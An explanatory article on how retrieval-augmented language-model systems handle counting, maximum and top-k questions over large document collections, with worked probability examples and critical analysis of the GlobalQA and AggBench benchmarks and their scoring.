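# Counting, Maximum and Top-k Questions over Large Document Collections as a Test of Language-Model Reliability

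## What counting, maximum and top-k questions require of a retrieval system

An aggregation question is one whose answer must be computed from many documents. Examples are how many contracts in an archive run past 2030, which of them is worth the most, which five are worth the most, and in what order they fall due. Database software has answered such questions since the 1970s, but only if the facts are in tables. Contracts, CVs and research papers are prose, and people now ask language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, about them. Aggregation questions are a demanding test of a model's reliability because each has a definite answer, overlooking one document can make the reply wrong, and a wrong reply reads as fluently as a right one.

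In the usual set-up, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks passages from a fixed collection of documents (the corpus), and a language model answers from those passages.

### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into short pieces called chunks, often a few hundred tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Developers train the model so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software stores the vectors in an index, and they stay the same whatever question comes later.

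When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The system scores each chunk by how closely its vector lines up with the question's, then passes the highest-scoring chunks to the language model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The operator sets the number of chunks to pass, called the retrieval limit, in advance; common settings are 5, 10, 20 and 50. A limit is necessary because the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is finite, and because irrelevant passages cost money and interfere with its answer.

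This works well for a lookup question. "When does the lease with Harlow Ltd expire?" needs one chunk, and if that chunk is anywhere among the twenty retrieved, the other nineteen do little harm. A multi-hop question needs a chain of documents. To find the country where a supplier's parent company has its seat, a system must take the supplier's name from a contract, the parent's name from an annual report and the seat from a company register. The chains are short. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two to four documents per question for two standard multi-hop tests, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

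An aggregation question may need dozens of documents or all of them. Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, ask who the youngest candidate is in a collection of CVs. A system must check every CV, since any one it misses could be the youngest candidate's. It can also be harder to know when to stop searching. In a chain, each document supplies the name to look for next, and the search ends at the last link. The documents needed for a count don't have to refer to one another, so a system that has found twenty contracts may be unable to tell from the text whether there are twenty more.

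A question's kind depends on the archive's contents as well as the question's wording. A "how many" question becomes a lookup if the archive contains a report stating that the firm holds 40 contracts of the relevant type.

### The set behind the answer

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, give the task a formal definition. A question q names one type of entity, T (contract, dataset, hotel), and a list of conditions φ1, …, φm, each of which is true or false of an entity. The answer set over a corpus C is

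Ans(q, C) = { e mentioned in C : type(e) = T, and φ1(e), …, φm(e) are all true }

Conditions can also combine with "or". A condition holds only where explicit text in the corpus supports it, and the model may not draw on outside knowledge, which ties the correct answer to the documents. Since a large corpus does not fit into one reading, Zhu and colleagues build the set from the chunks c1, …, cM:

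Ans(q, C) = Ans(q, c1) ∪ Ans(q, c2) ∪ … ∪ Ans(q, cM)

An entity that turns up in several chunks enters the set once.

The second formula assumes that one chunk is enough to decide whether an entity qualifies. If a contract's value is on page 1 and its governing law is on page 30, no single chunk shows both, and the union omits the contract. A more careful procedure collects, for each condition, all the entities that meet it anywhere in the corpus, then intersects the resulting sets. Conditions of absence must be checked against the whole contract, because no single chunk can establish that a contract lacks, for example, an arbitration clause.

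Once the set A is complete and each member e has a value v(e), such as the contract sum, computing the answer is ordinary arithmetic. A count is the size of A. A maximum or minimum (an extremum) is the member with the highest or lowest v. Sorting orders all of A by v, and the answer to a top-k question is the first k members in that order. An average is the sum of v over A, divided by the size of A.

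RAG takes the union over the retrieved chunks instead of over all chunks. If each chunk mentions one qualifying entity, a retrieval limit of 20 caps the count at 20, however well the model reads. The cap is higher if chunks list several entities. Raising the limit does not always help much. Zhu and colleagues tested limits from 5 to 50 chunks on research papers, using a plain RAG system with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Evidence recall, the share of the relevant chunks that the system found, stayed below 10% at every limit.

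### Where an answer can fail

An ambiguous question can cause trouble before any search begins. In an invented example from Zhu and colleagues, a field has 11 "high-impact" authors if the term means an h-index (a measure of how often others cite a researcher's papers) of at least 50, and 43 if it means the top 1% by citations. Each count is correct under its own definition, but a number alone does not show which definition was used, so the person who asked may never notice that it differs from the one they had in mind.

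A retrieval system can also miss a relevant item, and no later stage can restore it. One question Zhu and colleagues examined was how many papers apply to the legal domain. Plain RAG ranked one of the relevant chunks too low because the chunk's wording was very different from the question's. A method with a longer chain of reasoning did no better because it stopped searching once it had part of the evidence.

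The opposite mistake is a false inclusion, an item that does not belong, such as an unsigned draft or a contract that only mentions another contract's terms. In a count, misses and false inclusions offset each other, so the total can be correct even when the set of items is wrong.

A system may also find the right contract but misread its value, for example by mistaking the annual fee for the total, or dollars for pounds. As Koshorek and colleagues note, the number one million can appear in a document as 1,000,000, 1M or 1. Maximum questions are especially vulnerable to misreadings because the answer is the highest reading, which is more likely than the others to be a mistake. One misplaced decimal point can put a minor contract at the top of the list, but it changes a count of contracts above £1 million by at most one.

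If the archive holds a contract both as a signed copy and as a scan, and the system fails to merge these duplicates, the count is one too high and the contract may take two places in a top five, but the maximum is still correct. Sometimes the rule for merging duplicates is open to dispute. In another of Zhu and colleagues' invented cases, merging chemical compounds by a standard chemical identifier leaves 7,900, while comparing their names as strings leaves 10,200.

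The last stage is computation. A language model that adds or sorts in running text can drop or misplace an item even when every value it has is correct. Luo and colleagues name weak arithmetic as one of three causes of failure, along with chunking that breaks documents apart and retrieved text that is on topic but useless. This stage is the easiest to make reliable because the system can pass the values to a database or a short program. The answer can still be wrong if the set or the values are wrong.

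### Why similarity is a poor guide to conditions

The ranking often fails to put every qualifying chunk at the top, which makes missed evidence a bigger problem. Part of the reason is that a chunk's closeness in meaning to a question doesn't determine whether it satisfies the question's conditions.

A clause dated March 2019 and a clause dated March 2021 are almost the same text, but only the first meets the condition "signed before 2020". Koshorek and colleagues report that vector retrieval often handles such filters badly, and give "greater than 200 kg" as another example. Negation is harder still. The phrase "contracts without an arbitration clause" is close in meaning to passages about arbitration, which come largely from the contracts that the question excludes. The contracts that qualify may have no passage on the subject to retrieve. Whether a contract is the largest depends on every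 other contract in the archive, so a vector computed from one chunk cannot record it. A ranked list also does not show where the relevant chunks stop.

There is a mathematical side to this as well. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long the vectors must be if every possible set of r documents out of n is to be the result of some query. (The letter r keeps the number of relevant documents apart from the k of a top-k question.) All vectors have length 1, and the query must score each relevant document above each irrelevant one by a gap of at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d then satisfies

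d ≥ ln C(n, r) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways of choosing r documents from n. The proof is a packing argument. Two different sets need query vectors at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors do not overlap. All these balls lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

For sets of 40 contracts out of 1,000 and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 55 dimensions. The embedding models that Weller and colleagues tested have between 1,024 and 4,096, so the theorem rules out none of them at this scale. A companion result from Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, is more troubling for aggregation. It puts a ceiling on the gap that holds in any number of dimensions and is roughly 1/√r, where r is the set size, when the corpus is much larger than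 the set. For 40 out of 1,000 the ceiling is about 0.16, below the 0.2 that Weller and colleagues use as a realistic working figure. If every set of a given size has to be retrievable, larger sets leave less room between the last relevant document and the first irrelevant one.

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a corpus of 50,000 short profiles of invented people with 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct profiles. Leading embedding models of 2025, including Qwen3 Embeddings and Gemini Embeddings, struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles among their first 100 results. BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s, came close to a perfect score. On a reduced version with only 46 profiles, the best embedding model still put fewer than 60% of the correct profiles in the first two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that received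 all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, answered every question correctly. Since the profiles contained the answers, the embedding models' failure lay in comparing one vector with another.

Weller and colleagues blamed the number of dimensions, but later work has largely pointed to other causes. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that 2r + 1 dimensions are enough if any positive gap will do, which means 5 for LIMIT and 81 for the 40 contracts. Such a gap may be far too small to survive noise, but *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) showed that even a gap near the best possible size needs only a number of dimensions proportional to r · log(n/r), which increases very slowly as the corpus grows.

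S and colleagues prefer the explanation that LIMIT's long lists of likes are unlike the text used to train embedding models, and that similarity doesn't match relevance in LIMIT. They also stress crowding, in which more irrelevant documents score above relevant ones by chance as a corpus grows. When they merged a million web passages into a collection of scientific abstracts, the share of relevant documents in the first ten results fell by roughly 20%.

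Training on similar examples has not settled who is right, because the results conflict. Weller and colleagues raised the share of correct profiles in the first ten results to at most 2.8%, while S and colleagues reached about 40%. Weller and colleagues trained on likes that did not occur in the test, whereas S and colleagues randomly split the LIMIT questions into training and test sets, which probably made the task easier.

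The most direct evidence comes from *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, October 2026), which kept the document vectors fixed and calculated, for each question, a query vector that retrieves as many of the relevant documents as possible. Across 20 datasets, these ideal queries would have found over 95% of the relevant documents in nearly every case. The actual question encoders, DistilBERT and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, rarely found more than 50%, even after training on questions from the same dataset. This suggests that the document vectors are mostly usable and that the weak point is turning a question into the right vector. These results also overstate how well the encoders would do on counting questions, because the paper cut each ranked list at the true number of relevant documents, which is the answer a counting system has to find.

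The geometric limit returns when a question combines several conditions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of questions with m requirements, each of which a document can meet in several ways, and proves that single vectors need a number of dimensions exponential in m to rank the documents correctly. This is consistent with the figure of 2r + 1, because the relevant sets in the construction are enormous. The paper's practical test, ANDOR, contains 50,000 product descriptions, along with shopping requests that each have seven to nine mandatory requirements, such as colour (black, cream or brown) and material (denim or satin). Many of the products fail exactly one requirement, so they are wrong answers despite being very similar to the request.

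Every embedding model tested did poorly without special training. Jina Embeddings v4 allows an especially clean comparison because its two outputs, one vector for the whole text and one vector for each token, were trained together. The per-token vectors found about twice as many of the matching products as the single vector in the first two results, and about 60% more in the first hundred. Systems that keep a vector per token or add keyword search therefore lose less evidence, but they still return a ranked list with a cut-off.

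### A worked example with 1,000 contracts

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 contracts, of which 40 meet the conditions of a question, and a RAG system passes 20 contracts to a model that reads without error. Assume that all 20 are relevant, which is far better retrieval than the experiments above would suggest, and that a contract's chance of being among the 20 does not depend on its value.

The count comes out at 20 instead of 40, every time. The maximum is right half the time, since the most valuable contract has 20 chances in 40 of being in the retrieved group. For the top five, all five contracts must be there, and the probability of that is

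(20 · 19 · 18 · 17 · 16) / (40 · 39 · 38 · 37 · 36) ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4%. On average the system holds two and a half of the true top five and fills the remaining places with contracts from further down, so the reader still receives five plausible names. A complete ranking of the 40 is out of the question. The average value comes off best, because 20 contracts drawn without regard to value give an unbiased estimate of the mean, though seldom the exact figure.

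The maximum is right half the time only if a contract's value does not affect its chance of being retrieved. If valuable contracts were longer and shared more vocabulary with the question, retrieval would favour them and the maximum would be right more often. If they used unusual wording, it would be right less often. The count would be 20 in either case. Better retrieval also helps the three questions unequally. With 38 of the 40 contracts retrieved, the maximum is right 95% of the time and the top five is complete 76% of the time, but the count is still wrong.

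Suppose a model skips the search step and reads all 1,000 contracts one by one, catching 95% of the relevant ones and wrongly accepting 2% of the rest. It would accept 0.95 × 40 = 38 relevant contracts and 0.02 × 960 = 19.2 irrelevant ones, for a count of about 57. A third of the accepted contracts would be wrong because irrelevant contracts outnumber relevant ones by 24 to 1. If the errors are independent, the count has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the correct count of 40 would be rare. In an archive of 10,000 contracts with the same 40 relevant ones, the same model would count about 237.

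The maximum and top-five answers improve on retrieval but are still unreliable. If the wrongly accepted contracts have values distributed like those of the relevant ones, the maximum is right in a little under two-thirds of cases and the top five is entirely right in about 11%. For the maximum to be right, the model must accept the most valuable relevant contract, which happens 95% of the time, and that contract must be worth more than all of the roughly 19 wrongly accepted ones, which happens about 68% of the time.

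Someone who has measured both error rates on a sample of hand-checked contracts can correct the count by solving 0.95x + 0.02(1,000 − x) = 57.2, which gives x = 40. Solving the equation does not show which 38 of the 57 contracts belong, so it does not correct the maximum or the top five.

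## GlobalQA: 13,000 questions about 2,000 résumés

In October 2025, Luo and colleagues, based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, asked counting, maximum and top-k questions about real documents. Their test, GlobalQA, has more than 13,000 questions about more than 2,000 résumés from 23 professions. Standard RAG scored 1.51 out of 100. Its retrieval was poor, but the score also depends on what the questions ask for and how the test marks the answers.

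Extremum questions make up 33.9% of the test, top-k questions 33.9%, counting questions 16.7% and sorting questions 16.3% (the printed shares add up to 100.8%). Each question has between 2 and 50 relevant résumés, with 2 to 5 for 18.1% of questions, 5 to 10 for 13.4%, 10 to 20 for 25.9% and more than 20 for 42.6%. The main experiments limit retrieval to 20 résumés, so a single search cannot retrieve all the evidence for questions in the last group.

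### Building the questions backwards

Luo and colleagues computed each answer before writing its question. Lookup tests usually start with a question and have a person find the answer, but that is impractical when 13,000 questions each require a pass through 2,000 résumés. A program first generated a recipe of two to five steps: searches by keyword or meaning, "and" or "or" operations to combine their results, and a final count, maximum or minimum, sort, or top-k selection. After the program ran the searches, DeepSeek-V3, a language model from late 2024, went through the entire corpus to confirm the matches and add résumés the searches had missed. The program then calculated the gold answer, which the test treats as correct, from the resulting set and turned the recipe into an English question. Luo and colleagues discarded questions with more than 50 relevant résumés.

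DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each résumé met conditions such as being "a fast learner", and Luo and colleagues report no human check of those judgements, even on a sample. They argue that the gold answers are reliable because every step is deterministic, but this is a fair argument only for joining the sets and the final calculation. As with the contracts, small error rates matter. If DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepted 1% of the résumés it read, about 20 would be wrongly included for each condition.

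### What the published questions ask

The public dataset gives each question with its gold answer and the IDs of the relevant résumés. These examples, slightly shortened, come from its first 100 questions:

| Type | Question | Relevant résumés | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | How many documents are "about both wiring and director, or about simulation"? | 15 | 15 |
| Extremum | What is the biggest document ID among documents about "ASQ stats or engineering" and also interior design? | 2 | 203 |
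| Sort | Find "an accountant with knowledge of foreign currency revaluation" and sort the IDs in ascending order. | 16 | 1120, 1169, … 1918 |
| Top-k | What are the "top 2 most recent document IDs" for arts educators using smart boards, PRIDE Award recipients or clutch plate manufacturers? | 7 | 1797, 1339 |

The extremum, sorting and top-k questions all rank résumés by document ID, a number that identifies each résumé. Luo and colleagues illustrate their test with questions such as which field has the highest average years of experience, and their pipeline computes relevance scores, but the published questions don't use either kind of value for ranking. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also describes the answers as counts, single document IDs and lists of document IDs. All 30 top-k questions among the first 100 ask for the top 2.

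In GlobalQA, "most recent" means "with the highest ID", but nothing suggests that newer résumés have higher IDs. The numbering seems to follow profession, with graphic designers mostly between 115 and 214 and cooks and chefs mostly between 1,360 and 1,470. A model that took "most recent" literally and compared the dates in the résumés would probably be marked wrong.

GlobalQA therefore tests whether a system can find the right set of documents, but hardly tests whether it can read values out of them. The only value to compare is a serial number, so a system can't make errors like mistaking an annual fee for a total. Because the IDs are clustered by profession, a system can also miss relevant documents and still answer some smallest-or-largest questions correctly. For example, if a question asks for the smallest ID among people who are designers or chefs, a system can overlook every chef and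 still be right.

Some of the gold answers look wrong. One question counts the résumés that fit any of four descriptions, including "someone with a Bachelor's Degree", and its gold answer is 47, which is very hard to believe for a collection of 2,000 résumés. The limit of 50 relevant résumés probably makes this problem worse, because a question with such a broad condition stays in the dataset only if the pipeline missed most of the matches. A system that read every résumé correctly would give a much higher number and score zero.

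The English wording can also differ from the recipe. Another question asks for accountants who know about revaluing foreign currency and have "a Bachelor of Commerce degree or Word experience". Its gold answer has five IDs, but two of them, 990 and 1861, are missing from the list of 16 such accountants in the table's sorting example. The pipeline apparently applied the steps from left to right, so anyone with Word experience qualified, accountant or not. If so, at most five people in the corpus have Word experience.

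These are individual cases, and Luo and colleagues give no error rate for the gold answers as a whole. Counting questions are the most vulnerable to such errors, since a single wrong résumé usually changes the count but seldom changes the highest ID.

### How the test scores retrieval and answers

GlobalQA scores retrieval and answers separately. Each score is an F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that were returned). The results below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

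Document F1 compares the retrieved résumés with the relevant ones. If r résumés are relevant and the system retrieves exactly 20, the best possible score is

maximum document F1 = 2 · min(r, 20) / (r + 20)

Because standard RAG retrieves 20 résumés per question, even a perfect search cannot reach a document F1 of 1 unless exactly 20 résumés are relevant. With 50 relevant résumés, a perfect search has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.4, so the maximum F1 is 0.57. With only 2, the other 18 retrieved must be wrong, and the maximum is 0.18. Assuming that set sizes are spread evenly within each published band, perfect retrieval would average about 67 out of 100 on the whole test. Standard RAG scored 8.09, which on a question with 30 relevant résumés corresponds to finding about two of them.

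Luo and colleagues score the answers with what they describe only as the "standard token-level F1 score". Token F1 measures how many words the reply and the gold answer share, ignoring word order. If the gold answer is "12", the reply "12" scores 1. "There are 12 candidates" is just as correct, but only one of its four words matches, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and the score is 0.4. The evasive reply "between 10 and 12" also scores 0.4. "13" and "500" both score 0, although 13 is much closer to the correct answer.

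Scoring ignores the order of items in a list. If the gold answer is "1797, 1339", the reply "1339, 1797" gets full marks, so a complete answer to a sorting question gets full marks even in the reverse of the requested order. Spacing, however, may affect the score. The usual scoring script deletes punctuation before it splits the text into words, so "1797,1339", without a space, would become the single word "17971339" and score zero.

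Partial credit also varies by question type. Suppose a system finds 8 of the 16 accountants and no one else. If it lists those 8 in answer to the sorting question, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, for a score of 0.67. If the question had asked how many such accountants there are, the answer "8" would score zero. Scores should therefore be higher on sorting than on counting, even when retrieval is equally good for both.

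### GlobalRAG and the results

Luo and colleagues identified their three causes of failure (broken-up documents, useless passages and weak arithmetic) by examining existing systems' errors by hand, but they don't say how many errors each one caused. In their example of a broken-up document, a research paper's year of publication is in one chunk and its citation count in another, so a system cannot connect them. A useless passage might come from an article about citation analysis methods, which is on topic but lacks the citation counts.

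The paper's own system, GlobalRAG, needs no training and has a remedy for each cause. It computes one vector per résumé and retrieves whole résumés, 20 at a time, in up to ten rounds. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then removes the résumés it judges to have no information for answering the question. The main model passes the rest to one of four programs, which count, find a maximum or minimum, sort, or select the top k.

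The experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024, in versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 14B). Standard RAG searches once. FLARE searches again whenever the model's confidence in its own wording drops below a threshold, IRCoT after every step of reasoning. HyperGraphRAG first converts the documents into a network of entities and relations. With the 14B model, the scores were:

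| System | Count | Extremum | Sort | Top-k | Average | Document F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 8.09 |
| FLARE | 2.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| IRCoT | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 8.77 |
| HyperGraphRAG | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | – |
| GlobalRAG | 0.01 | 4.80 | 14.65 | 7.92 | 6.63 | 12.01 |

Some of these systems do much better on multi-hop questions than on GlobalQA. With the 7B model, IRCoT scored 41.10 on HotpotQA, a multi-hop test based on Wikipedia, and 33.50 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but 1.02 on GlobalQA. HyperGraphRAG scored 37.50 on HotpotQA and below 0.5 on GlobalQA at every model size. The gap is narrower on MuSiQue, where standard RAG scored 4.53 and FLARE 2.80.

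Luo and colleagues conclude that chaining a few documents and aggregating many are different tasks. That is likely, but the comparison also changes the type of answer. The answer to a multi-hop question is normally a name or date that appears in the text, whereas most GlobalQA answers are document IDs, which a system can give only if it kept track of which document each passage came from. *MARAG-R1*, a follow-up from the same group (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), traces one HyperGraphRAG failure step by step. The task was to find the smallest ID among documents on three topics. HyperGraphRAG searched for each topic in turn, but it had lost the IDs when it built its network. It treated the best-matching result as the one with the smallest ID and answered "1" instead of 21. Its near-zero scores on GlobalQA may be due more to losing document IDs than to failing to find relevant text.

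The same doubt applies to GlobalRAG's most dramatic result, which comes from a test that removed parts of the system. When Luo and colleagues replaced whole résumés with 512-token chunks, the average fell from 7.27 to 0.40. They could not calculate document F1 for the chunk version because its chunks did not mark document boundaries. If the model could not see which résumé a chunk belonged to, it could not name an ID, and the drop would not be evidence about scattered facts. Storing the document ID with each chunk would fix this problem.

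Removing the filter lowered the score from 7.27 to 6.74, and removing the calculation programs as well lowered it to 1.51, the standard RAG result. The programs therefore seem valuable, but the filter's contribution is doubtful. The full system scores 7.27 in this experiment and 6.63 in the main results, and Luo and colleagues don't explain the 0.64-point difference, which is larger than the 0.53 points the filter seems to add. Larger components helped only a little, with a larger embedding model raising the score from 7.27 to 8.63 and a larger filter raising it to 7.79.

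### The counting scores

GlobalRAG scored 0.01 out of 100 on counting questions with the 14B model, even though it has a program for counting. The score does not look like a misprint for 1. The published average across the four question types is 6.63, and weighting the types by their shares of the dataset gives 6.65 with a counting score of 0.01 and 6.81 with a score of 1.

A bare number in reply to a counting question scores either 1 or 0, so a system that always replies with a bare number has an average score equal to its correct replies divided by the number of questions. Most of the Fudan group's counting scores are multiples of 1/215, which suggests that the test set has 215 counting questions. On that assumption, standard RAG's 0.93% means two correct replies. GlobalRAG's 0.01% is about what it would score if one reply of some 100 words happened to contain the right number and the other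 214 replies were wrong. Long replies alone cannot explain such a low score, since five correct counts in replies of that length would have produced 0.05%. The 7B version's 2.79% would mean six correct replies.

GlobalRAG's program presumably counts without error, but it counts only the résumés it receives. On counting questions, the 14B system's document F1 was 12.92, so the program received a badly wrong set. On sorting questions, document F1 was 15.01, and the system scored 14.65 points because these questions give partial credit for such sets.

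FLARE scored exactly 2.33 on counting at all three model sizes, which would be five correct replies out of 215 each time. Its document F1 on those questions was 0.00, so it was answering without evidence. Gold counts range from 2 to 50, and if all 49 values were equally common, a system that always gave the same number would also get about four or five questions right. FLARE's replies would have to be published to show whether it did this. Its score is still higher than those of standard RAG, IRCoT and HyperGraphRAG at every model size.

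### Systems trained on such questions

Training has raised the scores far more than GlobalRAG's design did. MARAG-R1, which the Fudan group also published in October 2025, gives the model four tools: search by meaning, search by keyword, a document filter, and an aggregation tool that counts, ranks and combines sets. The model first learned to use them by imitating worked examples that GPT-4 had produced and that had passed a quality check. It then practiced on questions itself through reinforcement learning, with rewards for answering correctly, finding the relevant documents and avoiding too many tool calls.

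With Qwen2.5-14B, the trained system averaged 31.22, scoring 39.20 on extremum questions, 40.5 on sorting and 32.65 on top-k. The same model with the same tools but no training scored only 8.63, so access to tools explains little of the improvement. The trained model made an average of 6.3 tool calls per question, compared with 2.8 for the untrained model. Counting remained very weak at 6.05, or 13 correct out of 215, although document F1 on those questions had risen to 42.38.

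Part of the gain may come from learning how the questions were made. GlobalQA's recipes combine searches, set operations and a final calculation, and MARAG-R1's tools perform the same operations. For the question whose answer was 21, the system ran two searches, took the union of the results, ran a keyword search, took the union again and picked the smallest ID, much as the original recipe must have done. When Luo and colleagues removed one tool at a time and retrained the 7B model, removing keyword search cut the average from 27.35 to 13.03, while removing search by meaning cut it only to 20.21. That fits a test in which many conditions are keywords, such as "Atlas" or "Python". Questions that people wrote without a recipe would be a harder test of whether the skill carries over.

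The October 2026 study by Kim and colleagues includes newer runs on the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, though these models are still small. Their method, Retrieval Program Learning (RPL), trains the model to write short programs that search, merge the results and rerank them. The documents stay in the program's memory, and only what the program prints enters the model's context window, so a program can handle a hundred résumés without filling it.

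Kim and colleagues replaced token F1 with set F1, which extracts the whole numbers from the reply and the gold answer and compares them as two sets. "There are 12 candidates" now scores 1. Order still doesn't count, and the change of scoring rule means that their figures are not comparable with those from 2025. With Qwen3-8B they obtained:

| System | Count | Extremum | Sort | Top-k | Average | Document F1 |
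|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 1.03 | 4.98 | 7.10 | 4.30 | 4.35 | 12.81 |
| Search-R1 | 5.12 | 10.20 | 23.93 | 15.10 | 13.59 | 19.69 |
| MARAG-R1 | 3.26 | 8.46 | 22.36 | 14.25 | 12.08 | 24.17 |
| RPL | 6.05 | 14.43 | 34.58 | 21.37 | 19.11 | 32.97 |

Search-R1 is an agent, a model that works in steps and chooses what to search for next, and it has only one kind of search. In this comparison it did slightly better than MARAG-R1, which has four tools. The Fudan group had reported that MARAG-R1 did much better, scoring 31.22 against 2.93 for Search-R1 with the 14B model. Their Search-R1 figures may be unreliable, since all ten are identical for the 7B and 14B models, which looks like a copying error.

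MARAG-R1 was also at a disadvantage in the new runs. Kim and colleagues had to train it by reinforcement learning alone because the worked examples from GPT-4 are unpublished. In the Fudan group's own experiments, skipping the worked examples lowered the 14B system's score from 31.22 to 14.25, close to the 12.08 in the new runs. The worked examples seem to matter more than the choice of tools.

RPL found more of the relevant documents than any other system tested, but its counting score was 6.05, or 13 out of 215. With the 4B model, the score fell to 1.86, about what a system would get by giving the same answer to every question, even though document F1 on counting questions was 29.57.

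The model's instructions help explain why. In them, Kim and colleagues warn that the documents a program keeps are the answer set, so keeping too few misses matches and keeping too many inflates the count. Their example program for counting retrieves 20 documents by meaning and 20 by keyword, merges them, keeps the best 20 and prints how many it has. As long as the corpus has enough documents to fill the lists, that program prints 20 for every question. The instructions also suggest printing the titles, checking where the results stop being relevant and searching again with a better cut-off. After training, however, the models used only 1.00 to 1.27 retrieval turns per question, and each turn runs one program. They rarely searched again, so on counting questions they were in effect choosing the answer before seeing the documents.

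None of these experiments tests a leading commercial model of 2026, or the simplest alternative to retrieval, having a language model read all 2,000 résumés one at a time. DeepSeek-V3 read them this way when it checked the gold sets. A system that did the same would score well wherever it agreed with DeepSeek-V3, but it would lose marks if it correctly counted the people with a bachelor's degree.

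## AggBench: counting entities in research papers

On AggBench, a set of 362 counting questions published in February 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured how far each system's count was from the gold answer, whereas GlobalQA gives no credit for a count that is only slightly wrong. They also measured how much of the evidence each system found. Their own system, DFA, found by far the most, but its counts were further off than those of a plain RAG system that found almost none.

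### Building the test

Zhu and colleagues started AggBench with 45 research papers about graph-based RAG, in which software turns documents into a network of linked facts before searching them. They extracted the kinds of entity the papers mention most often, such as datasets, and based the questions' conditions on phrases that recur near those entities. One question is "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?" When they found no suitable kind of entity, they wrote questions about the number of papers instead, such as "How many documents mention Transformer?" Transformer is the network design behind most language models.

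A hundred of the questions have one condition. The other 262 combine two or three conditions, 220 of them with "or" and 42 with "and". The gold count is 5 or less for 197 of the 362 questions, and the largest is 29.

To produce the gold answers, a language model judged every pairing of a question with a chunk. Human annotators then checked the pairings the model had not ruled out and merged mentions of the same entity. They changed about 10% of the model's labels. This improves on GlobalQA, which reported no human check, but the annotators did not see pairings the model had ruled out. If it ruled any out wrongly, the gold count may be too low.

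The 45 papers yield 4,755 chunks, of which 294, or 6.18%, contain evidence for the questions. To make the search harder, Zhu and colleagues added unrelated documents until the corpus had 16,294 chunks. They used the keyword formula BM25 to score each candidate document against the original papers and kept those with mid-range scores, which excluded near-duplicates and documents on remote subjects. They also dropped questions about very generic types of entity, since the new documents might contain more matches. That left 178 evidence chunks, or 1.09% of the total. These chunks cover all the remaining questions, so the share for any one question is much smaller.

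A keyword score can't guarantee that the added documents contain no qualifying entities. If one of them describes a dataset for multi-hop questions, a system that correctly finds it loses marks. The expanded test also has fewer questions than the original, by an unstated number, so the extra documents alone don't account for differences between the two sets of results.

### Two measures of error

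If y is the gold count and ŷ is the system's count, the two errors are

absolute count error = |ŷ − y|

normalised count error = |ŷ − y| / y

Zhu and colleagues add a tiny constant to y to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct count is 4, an answer of 2 has an absolute error of 2 and a normalised error of 0.5. If the correct count is 400, an answer of 200 has the same normalised error but an absolute error of 200. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) argues for caution with percentage errors, using the same pairs of numbers in an example about forecasts of deaths.

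The normalised error also makes low guesses safer than high ones. A count that is too low has an error of at most 1, which is the error for answering zero, but the error for a count that is too high has no upper limit. For example, answering 20 when the true count is 2 gives an error of 9. *NGDBench* (2026), a test of questions over graphs and text, scores its aggregation answers by the squared difference between logarithms, which makes half the true count and twice the true count roughly equal mistakes.

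### Small errors with almost no evidence

The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini throughout. Among the systems in the table, HippoRAG searches a graph built from the documents, DeepNote searches in several rounds while keeping notes, and smolagents is an agent that writes its actions as code. On the expanded corpus, the results were:

| System | Mean normalised error | Median normalised error | Mean absolute error | Evidence recall |
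|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without documents | 1.770 | 1.000 | 3.741 | 0% |
| Plain RAG | 0.533 | 0.450 | 2.327 | 0.8% |
| HippoRAG | 0.456 | 0.414 | 2.351 | 9.2% |
| DeepNote | 4.174 | 0.667 | 10.760 | 3.1% |
| smolagents | 0.742 | 0.573 | 2.667 | 2.6% |
| DFA | 0.861 | 0.667 | 3.174 | 21.1% |

DFA found about 26 times as much evidence as plain RAG and did worse on all three measures of error.

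Plain RAG's counts cannot have come from its evidence. If a question has ten relevant chunks, a recall of 0.8% means the system found 0.08 of them on average, so it found none more than nine times out of ten. If it had counted only what the evidence supported, it would nearly always have answered zero, and its mean normalised error would have been close to 1. Its actual error was 0.533, so it was mostly guessing, or counting things that did not qualify, and its answers were fairly close to the gold answer.

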